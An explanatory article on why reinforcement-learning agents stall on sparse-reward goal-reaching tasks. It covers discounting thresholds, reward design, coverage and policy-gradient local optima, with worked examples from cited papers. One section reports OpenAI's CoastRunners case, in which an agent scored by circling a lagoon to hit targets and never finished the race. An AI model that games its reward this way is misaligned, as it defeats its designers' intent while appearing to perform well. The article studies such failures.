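# Sparse-Reward Goal-Reaching in Reinforcement Learning: Why Agents That Maximise Cumulative Return Stall, and What Changes When Rewards Are Combined Differently

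## What is a sparse-reward goal-reaching task, and what does it mean for an agent to stall?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. In a goal-reaching task, the designer cares about one outcome, such as a robot arm touching a target, and the simplest reward to specify is one given only when that outcome occurs. Agents often have difficulty learning from such rewards. Training can settle on behaviour that never reaches the goal, even when the agent is easily capable of reaching it.

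In *Point Maze*, one of Farama's simulated robotics tasks, an agent has to move a ball through a closed maze to a target. Ten times a second, the agent reads the target's coordinates and the state, which is four numbers giving the ball's position and velocity. It then chooses an action, a force of up to one newton in each of two directions, and the simulator computes the next state. Each step from one state to the next is called a transition. The agent earns a reward of 1 when the ball is within half a metre of the target and 0 otherwise. An episode is one attempt, from a fresh start to the next reset. In the smallest maze, a U-shaped corridor, a ball at one tip can be two cells from a target at the other, but a wall separates them and the route around it is six cells long.

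The agent's policy, written π, is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Here the policy would usually be a neural network, and at the start of training the agent pushes the ball roughly at random.

A reward is sparse if it is zero, or the same constant, everywhere except on success. A dense reward varies along the way. Farama's maze, for example, also has a dense version, where the reward rises smoothly as the straight-line distance to the target shrinks. Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, define the density of a reward as the share of all possible transitions that give more than the usual base reward, and count a task as sparse when that share is far below one. They also show that density doesn't reliably indicate difficulty. Their example has 101 transitions, three of which lead to the goal, so its density is about 0.03. Deleting up to four unrewarded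 transitions raised the density slightly, but an agent moving at random for 200,000 steps then found the exit less often, presumably because the deleted transitions had been useful.

### Return, value and bootstrapping

The standard objective is the cumulative return, the discounted sum of the rewards still to come:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. If γ is 0.99 and the episode ends when the ball arrives, an arrival after 100 steps is worth 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.37, and an arrival after 200 steps is worth about 0.14. Without discounting, both would be worth 1, so arriving sooner would not increase the agent's return.

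A value function gives the return that the agent can expect. Under a given policy, v(s) is the expected return from state s, and q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The Bellman equation ties the value of a state to the value of the state s′ that comes next:

v(s) = E[r + γv(s′)]

where E stands for the average over whatever is random in the policy and the environment. An agent that does not know v can turn this equation into a learning rule. It keeps an estimate for every state, and after each transition it moves the estimate for s towards r plus γ times the estimate for s′. This is bootstrapping: the target of the update contains another estimate. Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024), in *To the Max*, describe the result as a moving target, since the estimate on the right-hand side changes while training goes on.

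If all value estimates in the maze start at zero, bootstrapped updates leave them at zero until the ball first touches the target. The first arrival gives value only to the state just before the goal. The state before that one gains value in a later update, and so on back along the corridor.

### How agents learn

Value-based methods learn q and then act by picking the action with the highest estimate. In Q-learning, the best-known of them, the update after each transition is

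q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α[r + γ max q(s′, a′) − q(s, a)]

where α is the learning rate and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. As Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains, the deep-learning version replaces the table of q values with a neural network. It trains the network on random samples from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions, and computes the targets with a second copy of the network that changes only slowly.

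Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly by following the average of ∇ log π(a|s) · q(s, a), which raises the probability of an action in proportion to the return it leads to. REINFORCE, the classic version, uses the return the agent collected as its estimate of q(s, a), so if every episode in a batch returned zero, the update is zero. Practical versions usually subtract v(s) from q(s, a), so that an action gains probability only if it did better than the policy's average from that state. This reduces noise in the update without biasing its direction.

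Actor-critic methods train a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic) together. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), adding a critic makes learning steadier and more efficient than using the policy gradient alone. The experiments on stalling repeatedly use two actor-critic algorithms, PPO and TD3. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses the critic to estimate whether sampled actions did better than expected. TD3 builds on the deterministic policy gradient that Ding derives. Its actor outputs a single action and shifts it in the direction that increases the critic's estimate of q, so the actor has no direction to follow where that estimate is flat.

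### Writing the goal as a reward

Designers can turn "reach the goal" into a reward in several ways, and they also choose what happens when the agent gets there. *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis* (2024) uses a reward of 1 for entering a set of goal states and 0 otherwise. In Farama's *Push*, a robot arm slides a block across a table and receives −1 on every step until the block is within five centimetres of its target, and 0 while it is there. The arm has to keep the block in place because the episode continues until the simulator cuts it off after 50 steps. In *Point Maze*, a setting determines whether reaching the goal ends the episode.

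The table gives the cumulative return for four common choices when the agent first reaches the goal on step n. Where the episode continues, the return is for an agent that stays at the goal permanently.

| Reward | On arrival | Return | With γ = 0.99 and n = 100 | If the agent never arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere | Episode ends | γⁿ⁻¹ | 0.37 | 0 |
| 1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere | Agent stays | γⁿ⁻¹/(1 − γ) | 37 | 0 |
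| −1 on every step | Episode ends | −(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) | −63.4 | −100 |
| −1 away from the goal, 0 at it | Agent stays | −(1 − γⁿ⁻¹)/(1 − γ) | −63.0 | −100 |

Each formula is a constant plus a positive multiple of γⁿ, so under these assumptions all four rewards rank policies in the same order. The choice between them matters when the assumptions fail. A ball that rolls through the target and out the other side collects far less than one that stops there, even though both reached it. If the designer adds any other reward to the maze, ending the episode at the goal stops the agent from collecting it afterwards. Without discounting, −1 per step still penalises delay, whereas a single reward of 1 on arrival does not.

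In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared three rewards on Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm that has to bring its fingertip to a target. The first, a dense reward, was minus the distance to the target, with 1 for being inside it. The second gave 1 inside the target and 0 outside. The third gave −1 per step, and the episode ended only when the fingertip reached the target and had almost stopped moving. They trained 30 agents on each reward with the same actor-critic algorithm, soft actor-critic. Agents learned fastest with the dense reward and slowest with −1 per step, which also varied most between runs. For the finished policies, the ranking was reversed. Agents trained on −1 per step reached the target about three times faster in the easy version of the task and about twice as fast in the hard version, where they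 also outscored the dense-reward agents on the dense reward itself.

### Why return and success rate can disagree

The success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal, whatever the return. Designers usually want a high success rate, but the algorithm maximises return, and the policy with the highest return can have a lower success rate than another policy, even with the sparsest reward. Suppose a ball can take two routes through a maze. The short route has a pit in it, so the ball reaches the exit in 50 steps on 70% of attempts and is otherwise lost for good, while the long route takes 100 steps and always works. With a reward of 1 on arrival and γ at 0.99, the short route has an expected return of 0.7 × 0.99⁴⁹, or about 0.43, against 0.37 for the long route, so an agent that maximises return takes the short route and fails on 30% of attempts. With an undiscounted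 reward of −1 per step and long enough episodes, it would take the long route, because a lost ball keeps incurring the penalty until the episode ends.

When a task has more than one source of reward, an agent can get the highest possible return without ever reaching the goal. *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning* (Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues, 2020) uses a small grid as a test. The largest single reward, 9, is in the top row, and moving up to it incurs a penalty of 8. In all ten runs, ordinary Q-learning settled on the path along the bottom row, which has the highest possible return, 27.5. The path to the 9 has a return of 26.8. If the 9 marks the goal, Q-learning maximised return but had a success rate of zero.

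Success rates also need careful reading, because an agent can reach a goal without stopping there. In their maze experiments, Veviurko and colleagues ran 1,000-step episodes that continued after the ball reached the goal. They counted an episode as a success if the ball reached the goal at any point, whether it stopped there or rolled through. On Reacher, the arms that Vasan and colleagues had trained on the other two rewards did badly at the −1-per-step task, largely because they struggled to stop at the target.

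### Three causes of a stall

Training has stalled when the agent stops improving even though a policy that reaches the goal more reliably exists. A better policy may not exist, because in some tasks bad luck limits the success rate of any policy. It is also harder than it looks to tell whether an agent has stopped improving. Someone who ended the Reacher experiment early might well have dismissed the agents that ended up best. A flat learning curve is evidence of a stall only if training has had a fair amount of time, and it can't be used to identify the cause.

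An agent may stall because other behaviour earns a higher return than reaching the goal. Suppose that a designer, hoping to encourage progress, adds a reward of 0.1 for each step the agent spends at the halfway point of the maze, while reaching the exit gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. With γ at 0.99, waiting at the halfway point forever gives a return of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, while leaving for the exit gives at most 1. An agent with perfect knowledge of the maze would therefore stay at the halfway point, and more exploration or a better learning algorithm would only make an agent learn to wait there sooner. A purely sparse reward largely prevents this problem, apart from trade-offs between speed and reliability like the one with the pit.

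A second possibility is that the data never contain the goal. Most algorithms learn from what their current policy happens to do, and nothing guarantees that those data are enough to improve the policy. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) calls this the problem of coverage. An agent that explores by adding random noise to its pushes may never get the ball round the bend of the U. Vasan and colleagues counted how often an untrained policy reached the goal in its first 20,000 steps, varying the count by changing the time limit on attempts. More early hits went with better learning on four simulated tasks. Their rule of thumb is at least ten hits. At that rate, with 256 transitions in each training batch, about one batch in eight includes an arrival at the goal. The time limit also changes how often the agent restarts from a new position, so the hit count may not be the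 whole explanation, but it is easy to measure before a long run.

The third and most puzzling cause is that the updates fail to produce a policy that returns to the goal, even though the agent has reached it and the transitions are in the replay buffer. The value of the goal may spread too slowly from state to state, or the network may lose it among thousands of unrelated updates. Veviurko and colleagues slowed learning in this way in a chain of just five states by skipping most of the updates at the goal.

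A theorem about Q-learning helps to separate the causes of stalling. Ding states it for tasks with finitely many states and actions and bounded rewards. If the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates shrink neither too fast nor too slowly, the table of estimates converges to the optimal q. This q is optimal for the cumulative return, so the agent can still stall if that objective favours the halfway point. The agent also cannot meet the requirement to try everything if the ball never rounds the bend. Finally, the theorem assumes a table and unlimited time for updates, whereas an agent steering a ball through continuous space uses a neural network and has limited training time.

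In practice, each cause can make the others worse. Veviurko and colleagues also tested reward schemes that gave small rewards in some cells of the maze on the way to the goal. All the agents quickly learned to stay in one of the rewarded cells, although going on to the goal was the better policy under every scheme tested. To leave, an agent needed examples of moves to a better cell, and it collected fewer of these when the rewarded cells were further apart. Agents using the standard algorithms, which maximise the sum of rewards, then tended to stay where they were, while those using versions that maximise the largest discounted reward needed fewer examples to leave. The buffer would have held few goal transitions in those runs, but one could not tell from that count alone whether the agents needed more data or better use of the data they had.

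## When does the discounted sum itself favour staying away from the goal?

A reward at a halfway point can make waiting there the optimal policy, as in the maze example. In a small task, one can work out by hand how large that reward has to be.

### A five-state chain

Veviurko and colleagues use a chain of five states, s₀ to s₄. In each state the agent can move left, stay or move right. Entering or staying in the goal, s₄, earns a reward of 1. Entering or staying in the halfway point, s₂, earns a smaller reward x, between 0 and 1. All other actions earn no reward.

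Suppose the agent is in s₂ and γ is 0.99. If it stays forever, its return is

x + γx + γ²x + … = x/(1 − γ) = 100x.

If the agent leaves s₂, the step to s₃ gives no reward and the next step gives 1. If it can then stay in s₄ and receive 1 on every later step, leaving is worth γ/(1 − γ) = 99, so it leaves when x is below 0.99. But if the episode ends at s₄, the agent receives the 1 only once. Leaving is then worth 0.99, so the agent leaves only when x is below 0.0099, and a halfway reward of one hundredth of the goal's reward is enough to keep it in s₂ permanently.

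Waiting a while before leaving for the goal doesn't help either. The return for waiting k steps and then leaving is a weighted average of the return for staying forever, with weight 1 − γᵏ, and the return for leaving at once, with weight γᵏ, so it can't exceed the larger of those two returns.

In general the threshold for x is γ if the agent can stay at the goal, and γ(1 − γ) if the goal ends the episode. (Veviurko and colleagues, who study the first version, describe going to s₄ as optimal for every x between 0 and 1. Strictly, x has to be below γ.)

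| γ | Agent leaves s₂ if x is below: goal can be held | Agent leaves s₂ if x is below: goal ends the episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.000999 |

Over this range, raising γ favours reaching the goal if the goal keeps giving reward, because its value soon exceeds that of the halfway reward. If the goal gives reward only once, raising γ favours waiting, because the goal's value barely rises while the value of waiting grows tenfold with each 9 added to γ (from 0.99 to 0.999, for example).

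Both thresholds fall as the goal gets farther away. If the goal is 100 steps from the waiting place instead of two, and γ is 0.99, they fall to about 0.37 and 0.0037. The designer can compensate with a larger goal reward. With x at 0.1 and a goal that ends the episode, the chain needs a goal reward above 10.1, and a goal 100 steps away needs one above 27. To choose the reward, the designer needs a rough idea of the route's length, which they may not have until some agent has found the route.

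*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives an example in which the agent's choice flips twice as γ rises. At a fork, the left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately. The right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50, so its discounted return is 50γ(1 − γ). The agent goes right only if γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Below that range, the 50 is discounted too heavily, and above it, the −50 cancels most of the gain. The arithmetic is the same as in the chain with x at 0.2 and a goal that ends the episode.

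### The boat that did not finish the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known real case, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Players score by hitting targets along the route and get no direct reward for progress around the course, although most people would take the aim to be finishing quickly, ideally ahead of the other boats. OpenAI had assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race, and had included the game in an internal benchmark.

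The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep knocking over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but it scored 20 percent higher on average than human players.

Like s₂ in the chain, the lagoon offers a modest reward that never runs out. In DeepMind's (2020) interpretation, the reward for hitting targets changed the optimal policy from racing to circling. OpenAI reports that circling scored more than the agent could have earned by completing the course normally. Since circling already had the higher undiscounted score, changing γ to bring the agent's objective closer to that score would not have fixed the problem. The 20 percent figure compares the agent with people, who were presumably trying to finish, so it doesn't give the margin over the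 best possible race. It shows that circling beat the behaviour OpenAI wanted, but not that circling was the optimal policy.

### How discounting trades reliability for speed

Rewarding only the goal removes the incentive to stay in the lagoon, but the agent may still take a fast, risky route, like the one with the pit. How much risk it accepts depends on γ and the number of steps saved. Suppose one route takes 2 steps and works with probability 0.9, while another takes 20 steps and always works. With a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.99 applied at every step, the short route has an expected return of 0.9 × 0.99² = 0.882, and the long one 0.99²⁰ = 0.818. The optimal agent therefore takes the short route, even though it fails on one attempt in ten.

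More generally, an agent will give up a route that always reaches the goal for one that saves k steps and succeeds with probability p whenever p is greater than γᵏ. At γ = 0.99, it would accept any success rate above about 83% to save 18 steps. Its preference between the two routes reverses only when γ exceeds about 0.994.

Koenig and Liu (2002), in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, studied this problem for robots that can get trapped, such as on a steep slope or a staircase. They compared a reward for reaching the goal with a penalty for every action. They proved that with the penalty and no discounting, the plan with the highest expected reward also reaches the goal, if that is possible. With discounting, neither the reward nor the penalty guarantees this.

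Without discounting, the penalty for a trapped robot keeps growing, as it did for the ball lost in the pit, so any chance of a fall gives a plan an expected return of minus infinity. With γ at 0.99, a robot stuck at the bottom of a staircase loses only 100 in total, and a 10% chance of that lowers the expected return by 10. The expected returns for the two routes above are about −11.8 for the risky route and −18.2 for the certain one, so the robot takes the risky route whichever form of reward the designer picks.

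The guarantee is also less useful when every plan carries some risk of a permanent trap. Every plan then has an expected return of minus infinity under the undiscounted penalty, whether its risk is 1% or 50%. An undiscounted reward of 1 for arrival does separate these plans, because its expected value is the success rate, but it doesn't discourage delay.

Koenig and Liu also explain discounting as an attitude to risk. If w is the undiscounted penalty for a route (−20 for 20 steps), the discounted goal reward is (1/γ)ʷ, an exponential curve that gets steeper as w rises. An agent that maximises the average of such a curve prefers a gamble to a certain outcome with the same average w. With γ = 0.99, an even chance of 2 or 38 steps is worth about 0.831, while a certain 20 steps is worth 0.818, although the average length is the same and both options always reach the goal. A trap is an extreme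 bad outcome, in which w goes to minus infinity but the reward only falls to zero. In their words, such agents are "optimistic in the face of uncertainty". They offer a remedy, the Selective State-Deletion Method, that works alongside standard planners.

If the only reward is for success and it comes at the end of an attempt of limited length, a γ close enough to 1 also solves the problem. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, show why with an approximation. Let p be a policy's success rate and L the average length of its successful attempts. For γ near 1,

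return ≈ p × [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)]

with an error that shrinks with the square of 1 − γ. As γ approaches 1, the bracket approaches 1 and p decides the ranking. Length then matters only between policies with equal success rates. A policy that stays optimal for all γ sufficiently close to 1 therefore has the highest possible success rate and, among the policies that achieve it, the shortest successful attempts.

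Ayoub and colleagues tested the idea on language models that solve mathematics problems, where the goal is a correct answer and each token of reasoning counts as a step. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, discounting cut Qwen2.5 7B's average response from 218 tokens to 170, while accuracy stayed at 91%. On the harder MATH set, the average fell from 491 tokens to 385 and accuracy went from 64.80% to 64.55%. For each model and dataset, they tried several values of γ and reported the one that gave the shortest responses without reducing accuracy in training. The results are good evidence that a harmless γ existed, but finding it took a search. When they varied γ for a smaller model, stronger discounting kept shortening the responses and could reduce accuracy, as expected from the approximation.

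### Why raising γ may not close the gap

One argument for always setting γ as close to 1 as possible comes from a theorem in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023). The paper proves that every task with finitely many states and actions has a threshold below 1, and that when γ is above this threshold, every policy with the highest discounted return also has the highest long-run average reward.

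The value of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of two policies, plotted against γ, either coincide or cross a finite number of times. If we count only policies that always take the same action in the same state, the agent has finitely many. There is therefore a last crossing somewhere below 1, and the ranking of the policies stays the same for every γ between that crossing and 1.

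The last crossing can be extremely close to 1. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) reviews constructions with random transitions in which 1/(1 − γ) has to be on the order of 2 to the power n/3, where n is the number of states. For 60 states that is about a million, or a γ of roughly 0.999999. These are worst cases, and an ordinary maze may need a much lower γ. But raising γ generally makes learning harder. For some methods that learn without knowing the transition probabilities, the number of samples needed scales with the cube of 1/(1 − γ), so going from 0.99 to 0.999 could require a thousand times as many.

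Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* that raising γ can fail altogether when the agent can cycle between states. Their example has three states, and the episode ends at s₃. In s₁, the agent can stay or move to s₂, and either action gives a reward of −1. In s₂, it can finish by moving to s₃, for a reward of −1, or return to s₁, for a reward of γ. Each round trip adds −1 + γ to the total return, a net loss, so cycling forever has a total return of minus infinity, while finishing from s₁ has a total return of −2. With discounting, cycling from s₁ is worth −1 and finishing is worth −1 − γ, so cycling has the higher discounted return for every γ below 1.

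This example does not contradict the theorem, because Grand-Clément and Petrik's result is for a task with fixed rewards, and here the reward is γ itself, so the task changes whenever γ does. If the reward for going back is fixed at 0.99, finishing becomes the better policy once γ exceeds about 0.9967. The example still matters in practice. When a round trip loses only a little, 1 − γ has to be smaller than about a third of that loss before the agent stops cycling, and the designer will seldom know the loss in advance.

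Yin and colleagues also derive an upper bound on how much total return an agent loses by training on the discounted return. One term in the bound is proportional to (1 − γ) times the length of the longest possible episode, and fitting the discounted Bellman equation more accurately doesn't reduce it. With cycles, episodes can be infinitely long, so the bound is infinite. An infinite upper bound is compatible with no loss at all, so it doesn't show how large the loss is. Their stronger argument against relying on γ is that it makes training less stable and slows convergence.

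Their first remedy is to assign a value to the end state. In the example, a value of 2/γ for s₃ makes finishing the best policy under both objectives. For deterministic tasks with the same reward on every step, they work out exactly which values make discounted and total return rank policies in the same order. With a reward of −1 per step, the end state must be worth more than −1/(1 − γ), which is −100 when γ is 0.99. Below that value, the order reverses and the optimal agent avoids finishing.

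Some goals call for a different objective, because a higher γ makes the agent less reliable. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, consider tasks in which the agent has to keep coming back to a goal forever, such as a patrol. In their example, action A always leads to a loop that passes the goal every second step. Action B leads with probability α to a loop that is at the goal on every step, and otherwise to a dead end. With a reward of 1 per visit, A is worth 1/(1 − γ²) and B is worth α/(1 − γ), so the agent picks B when

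α > 1/(1 + γ).

For the agent to choose B, B has to succeed about two times in three when γ is 0.5, but only slightly more than half the time when γ is 0.99. At 0.99, an agent that could have succeeded every time therefore accepts almost a 50% chance of permanent failure. *DeepLTL* (2024) uses a variant in which the risky action fails 1% of the time, and the standard return leads to the wrong choice there too.

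The theorem about the threshold holds here as well, but it concerns average reward. A has an average reward of one half and B of α, so B is better by that standard whenever α is above one half. But the designer wanted to maximise the success rate. Voloshin and colleagues address this by discounting only the visits to the goal and not the steps between them. This makes both loops equally good, so the choice depends on the probability of getting into one.

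### Why not stop discounting?

The designer could remove discounting by setting γ to 1, and for short episodes that may work well, but the Bellman equation can then have more than one solution. Baldan, Gurke and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Approximating Fixpoints of Approximated Functions*. An agent can move back and forth between two states without reward or penalty, and the only reward is 2, for leaving from one of them. Both states therefore have a value of 2, but the equation also holds if the agent estimates both at 3, because each state can lead to another with an estimate of 3. An overestimate from early in training may never go away. With γ at 0.99, the false value would shrink with every pass between the two states until only the correct one remained. As a compromise, Baldan and colleagues propose a damping factor that works like a discount and fades out as the estimates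 are updated.

A maze is full of such pairs of states, because the ball can nearly always roll back to where it was. Most designers therefore keep some discounting and tune γ by experiment. Samiei and colleagues tested how the best value depends on where the rewards are. Their agent collected 40 items, each worth 1, from two clusters on a grid. They trained it with ten values of γ, from 0.5 to 1, and varied how far the items were scattered. When the clusters were tight, the best value was 0.938, which corresponds to a horizon, 1/(1 − γ), of about 16 steps. When the items were more spread out, it was 0.969, or about 32 steps. Reducing the number of items per cluster from 20 to 2 also favoured higher values.

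In a separate task, the same kind of agent had to reach a goal worth 40 points while avoiding lava cells that each carried a penalty of 0.1. Horizons between 32 and 512 steps worked best, and γ = 1 was not among the best values. The study was small, with five or ten runs per setting and tables instead of neural networks, so the exact numbers probably won't carry over to other tasks. But the results suggest that the objective doesn't fully explain the agents' performance. Samiei and colleagues scored the agents mainly on total reward per episode, which is what an agent with γ = 1 tries to maximise. If lower values of γ did better on that score, the advantage must have come from how the agents learned.

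## Why can policy-gradient training settle on a poor policy when reaching the goal pays more?

A policy-gradient agent can settle on a poor policy even when reaching the goal earns the highest return. It changes its policy in small steps, each in the direction that raises the return fastest from the current policy, and that direction can lead away from the goal.

If J is the expected return and θ stands for the policy's parameters, the direction is

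∇J(θ) = E[Σₜ γᵗ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) q(sₜ, aₜ)]

where the sum runs over the steps of an episode. If the current policy never reaches a reward, every q is zero, and so is the gradient. As Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, point out, this is true however bad the policy is.

More often the policy has some small chance of success, and the gradient shrinks with that chance. Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, show that the gradient's length is at most εRκ/(1 − γ), where ε is an upper limit on the chance of a reward, R is the largest reward and κ is the greatest length of ∇ log π. The limit ε must hold for every policy, so the bound is informative only if rewards are rare even for an agent that does the task well. Sampling adds a further difficulty. If one episode in 1,000 succeeds and a batch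 holds 100 episodes, about 90% of batches contain no success, so REINFORCE makes no update from them.

### A corridor with an early exit

Suppose an agent starts at one end of a corridor of ten states. Going left on the first move ends the episode with a reward of 0.1. Going right ten times in a row earns 1. Going left at any later point ends the episode with nothing. There is no discounting, and the policy has a single parameter θ, the probability of going right, which it uses in every state. The expected return and its slope are

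J(θ) = 0.1(1 − θ) + θ¹⁰
J′(θ) = −0.1 + 10θ⁹

| θ | Return | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | −0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.070 | −0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.051 | −0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.046 | 0.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.058 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.127 | 1.24 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 9.90 |

The best policy is θ = 1, which always reaches the goal. But the slope is negative below about 0.60, so an agent that starts at 0.5 and follows the gradient in small steps ends at θ = 0, with a return of 0.1. (Scoring the agent on the best of several attempts would lower the threshold.)

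The slope at 0.5 is a sum over the ten states. In the first, leaving is worth 0.1 and going right is worth only 0.5⁹, or about 0.002, because the agent will probably turn left later, so that state contributes −0.098. Going right is better in each of the other nine, but the agent seldom reaches them, so together they contribute only 0.018. Given how the agent behaves in the rest of the corridor, leaving at once is the better choice.

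Neither the objective nor a shortage of samples causes this failure. Reaching the goal returns ten times as much as taking the exit, and the calculation uses the exact gradient, which includes the goal's contribution. A larger batch would only make the agent move towards the exit more reliably.

One might suspect the single parameter, since the agent cannot learn to go right at the end of the corridor without also changing what it does at the start. But the problem remains if each state has its own probability of going right, θ₁ to θ₁₀. The return is then

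J = 0.1 + θ₁(P − 0.1), where P = θ₂θ₃…θ₁₀.

Going right at the start raises the expected return only if P, the probability of going right in every later state, is above 0.1. That requires an average probability of about 0.77 in those states. If they all start at 0.5, P is 0.002, so the gradient lowers θ₁. The gradient for each later state is proportional to θ₁, so learning in those states slows as θ₁ falls and stops when it reaches zero. If all ten probabilities start at the same value, the agent ends at the exit whenever that value is below about 0.62, so separate parameters make the problem slightly worse.

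Starting episodes at random points in the corridor does help. In the last state, going right earns 1 and going left earns nothing, whatever the agent does elsewhere. The agent learns to go right there, then in the state before it, and so on back to the start. In this corridor, random starts are enough even with a single shared θ, because they make the slope positive everywhere.

### When every stopping point is optimal

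Random starts are not always enough. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) shows this with an example that has two states, left and right. On each step the agent chooses which state to be in next. The reward is −1 for staying on the left, 0 for staying on the right, and −2 for moving in either direction. If γ is above 0.5, the best policy is to go right and stay there. The policy again has one parameter, the probability θ of choosing right in either state.

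The average cost per step is 1 + 2θ − 3θ². It rises from 1 at θ = 0 to 4/3 at θ = 1/3, then falls to 0 at θ = 1. With γ close to 1, an agent that starts below about one third therefore learns to stay on the left forever. While it mostly chooses left, moving right costs 2, and it usually moves back at a cost of another 2. Starting half the episodes on the right doesn't change this.

The agent's policy class doesn't allow the improvement it needs. If the policy nearly always chooses left, the best immediate improvement is to keep choosing left in the left state and switch to right in the right state, which a single θ cannot do. Bhandari and Russo call a policy class closed under policy improvement if, for every policy in the class, it also contains the policy that takes the best action in each state according to the current q. The two-state class isn't closed, even though it contains the optimal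 policy. A class with a separate probability for every action in every state is always closed.

Bhandari and Russo prove that every stationary point, where the gradient gives no direction of improvement, is optimal under three main conditions. The policy class must be closed under policy improvement, the starting states must cover every state an optimal policy visits, and the one-step improvement problem must have no suboptimal stationary points. Under these conditions, switching to another policy in the class for one step from a stationary point gives no improvement on average over the states the agent visits. Because the class is closed, no change of action would help in any of those states. The starting distribution ensures that the agent visits every state an optimal policy would, so its policy satisfies the Bellman equation for the optimal value in those states.

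They also describe a chain that fails only the condition on starting states. The agent starts at the left end, and its policy sets a separate probability of going left in each state. Each step gives a reward of −1 at the left end, −2 in the middle and 0 at the right end. If the agent always goes left, it never leaves the first state, so the gradient for every other state is zero. Stepping right once from the first state gives a lower return than staying. Always going left is therefore a local optimum even though the policy class is closed, for the same reason as in the corridor.

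For tasks with a fixed number of steps and separate policy parameters for each step, the policy class only has to contain an optimal policy and doesn't need closure, provided that the starting states cover every stage of the task and the one-step problem is well behaved.

Agarwal and colleagues quantify how much the starting states matter. For a policy with a separate probability for each state and action, their bound on the number of gradient updates grows with the square of a mismatch coefficient, which is the largest ratio, over all states, between the share of time an optimal policy spends in a state and the probability of starting there. The coefficient is at most S if episodes start evenly across all S states, but it is infinite if they always start in one state and the optimal policy visits any other. In a simulator the designer can usually choose where episodes start, but someone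 training a physical robot often can't.

### Local optima and plateaus

An agent that has settled at the corridor's exit is at a local optimum, so training it for longer in the same way won't help. On a plateau, the gradient points towards policies that reach the goal, but it is so small that each update hardly changes the policy.

Without the exit reward, the return in the corridor with one shared θ is θ¹⁰. This has a plateau at small θ, but its slope is positive for every θ above zero. With exact gradients and a learning rate of 0.01, an agent starting at θ = 0.5 needs about 320 updates to reach θ = 1. From 0.2 it needs about 490,000, and from 0.1 about 125 million.

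A very small exit reward can turn the plateau back into a trap, because it only has to outweigh the slope towards the goal. An agent at 0.5 will head for the exit if the reward there is 0.02, and at 0.1 any reward above a hundred-millionth is enough.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that plateaus can be exponentially flat. Their example is a chain of H + 2 states with four actions, only one of which moves the agent forward. The only reward is at the far end, and γ is H/(H + 1). Suppose the policy gives every action some probability, but gives the forward action less than 1/4 in every state. Then, for every order k up to H/(40 log 2H) − 1, the kth derivative of the return has a size of at most

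(1/3)^(H/4).

Meanwhile, the policy's return falls short of the best possible by at least (H + 1)/8, minus a term that quickly becomes negligible as H grows. The higher derivatives matter because some optimisation methods use the surface's curvature to escape flat regions, and here the curvature almost vanishes too.

The constants in this result are loose, so the bound does not apply to the gradient until H is about 560. At H = 1,000 it covers the first two derivatives, with a value of around 10⁻¹¹⁹. The result also applies only to gradient methods. Algorithms designed to explore can solve the same chain with a number of samples that grows only polynomially.

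Morere, Francis and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistically Complete Exploration*, mapped the return for MountainCar, a simple control task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Their policy had only two parameters, so they could plot the return for each combination. Much of the plot was a plateau where the gradient was zero. They trained the policy with TRPO, a predecessor of PPO that limits how far each update changes the policy. The parameters drifted without direction for 1,000 iterations from a standard random initialisation, but converged when training started in a region with a slope.

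Such wandering is less likely to succeed when the policy has more parameters. In d dimensions, where d is at least 3, a random walk that starts at distance R from the centre of a ball of radius r has probability (r/R)^(d−2) of ever entering the ball. If the ball's radius is half that distance and the policy has 12 parameters, the chance is about one in a thousand. This assumes that noise keeps moving the parameters, which would not happen under plain REINFORCE because its update there is exactly zero.

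Experiments with REINFORCE in *Zero Collapse* (2026) are consistent with this explanation. With one common network initialisation, most runs received no reward from the start and never recovered. A more careful initialisation gave the agents some informative actions to learn from, but some runs later drifted into a region with little learning signal.

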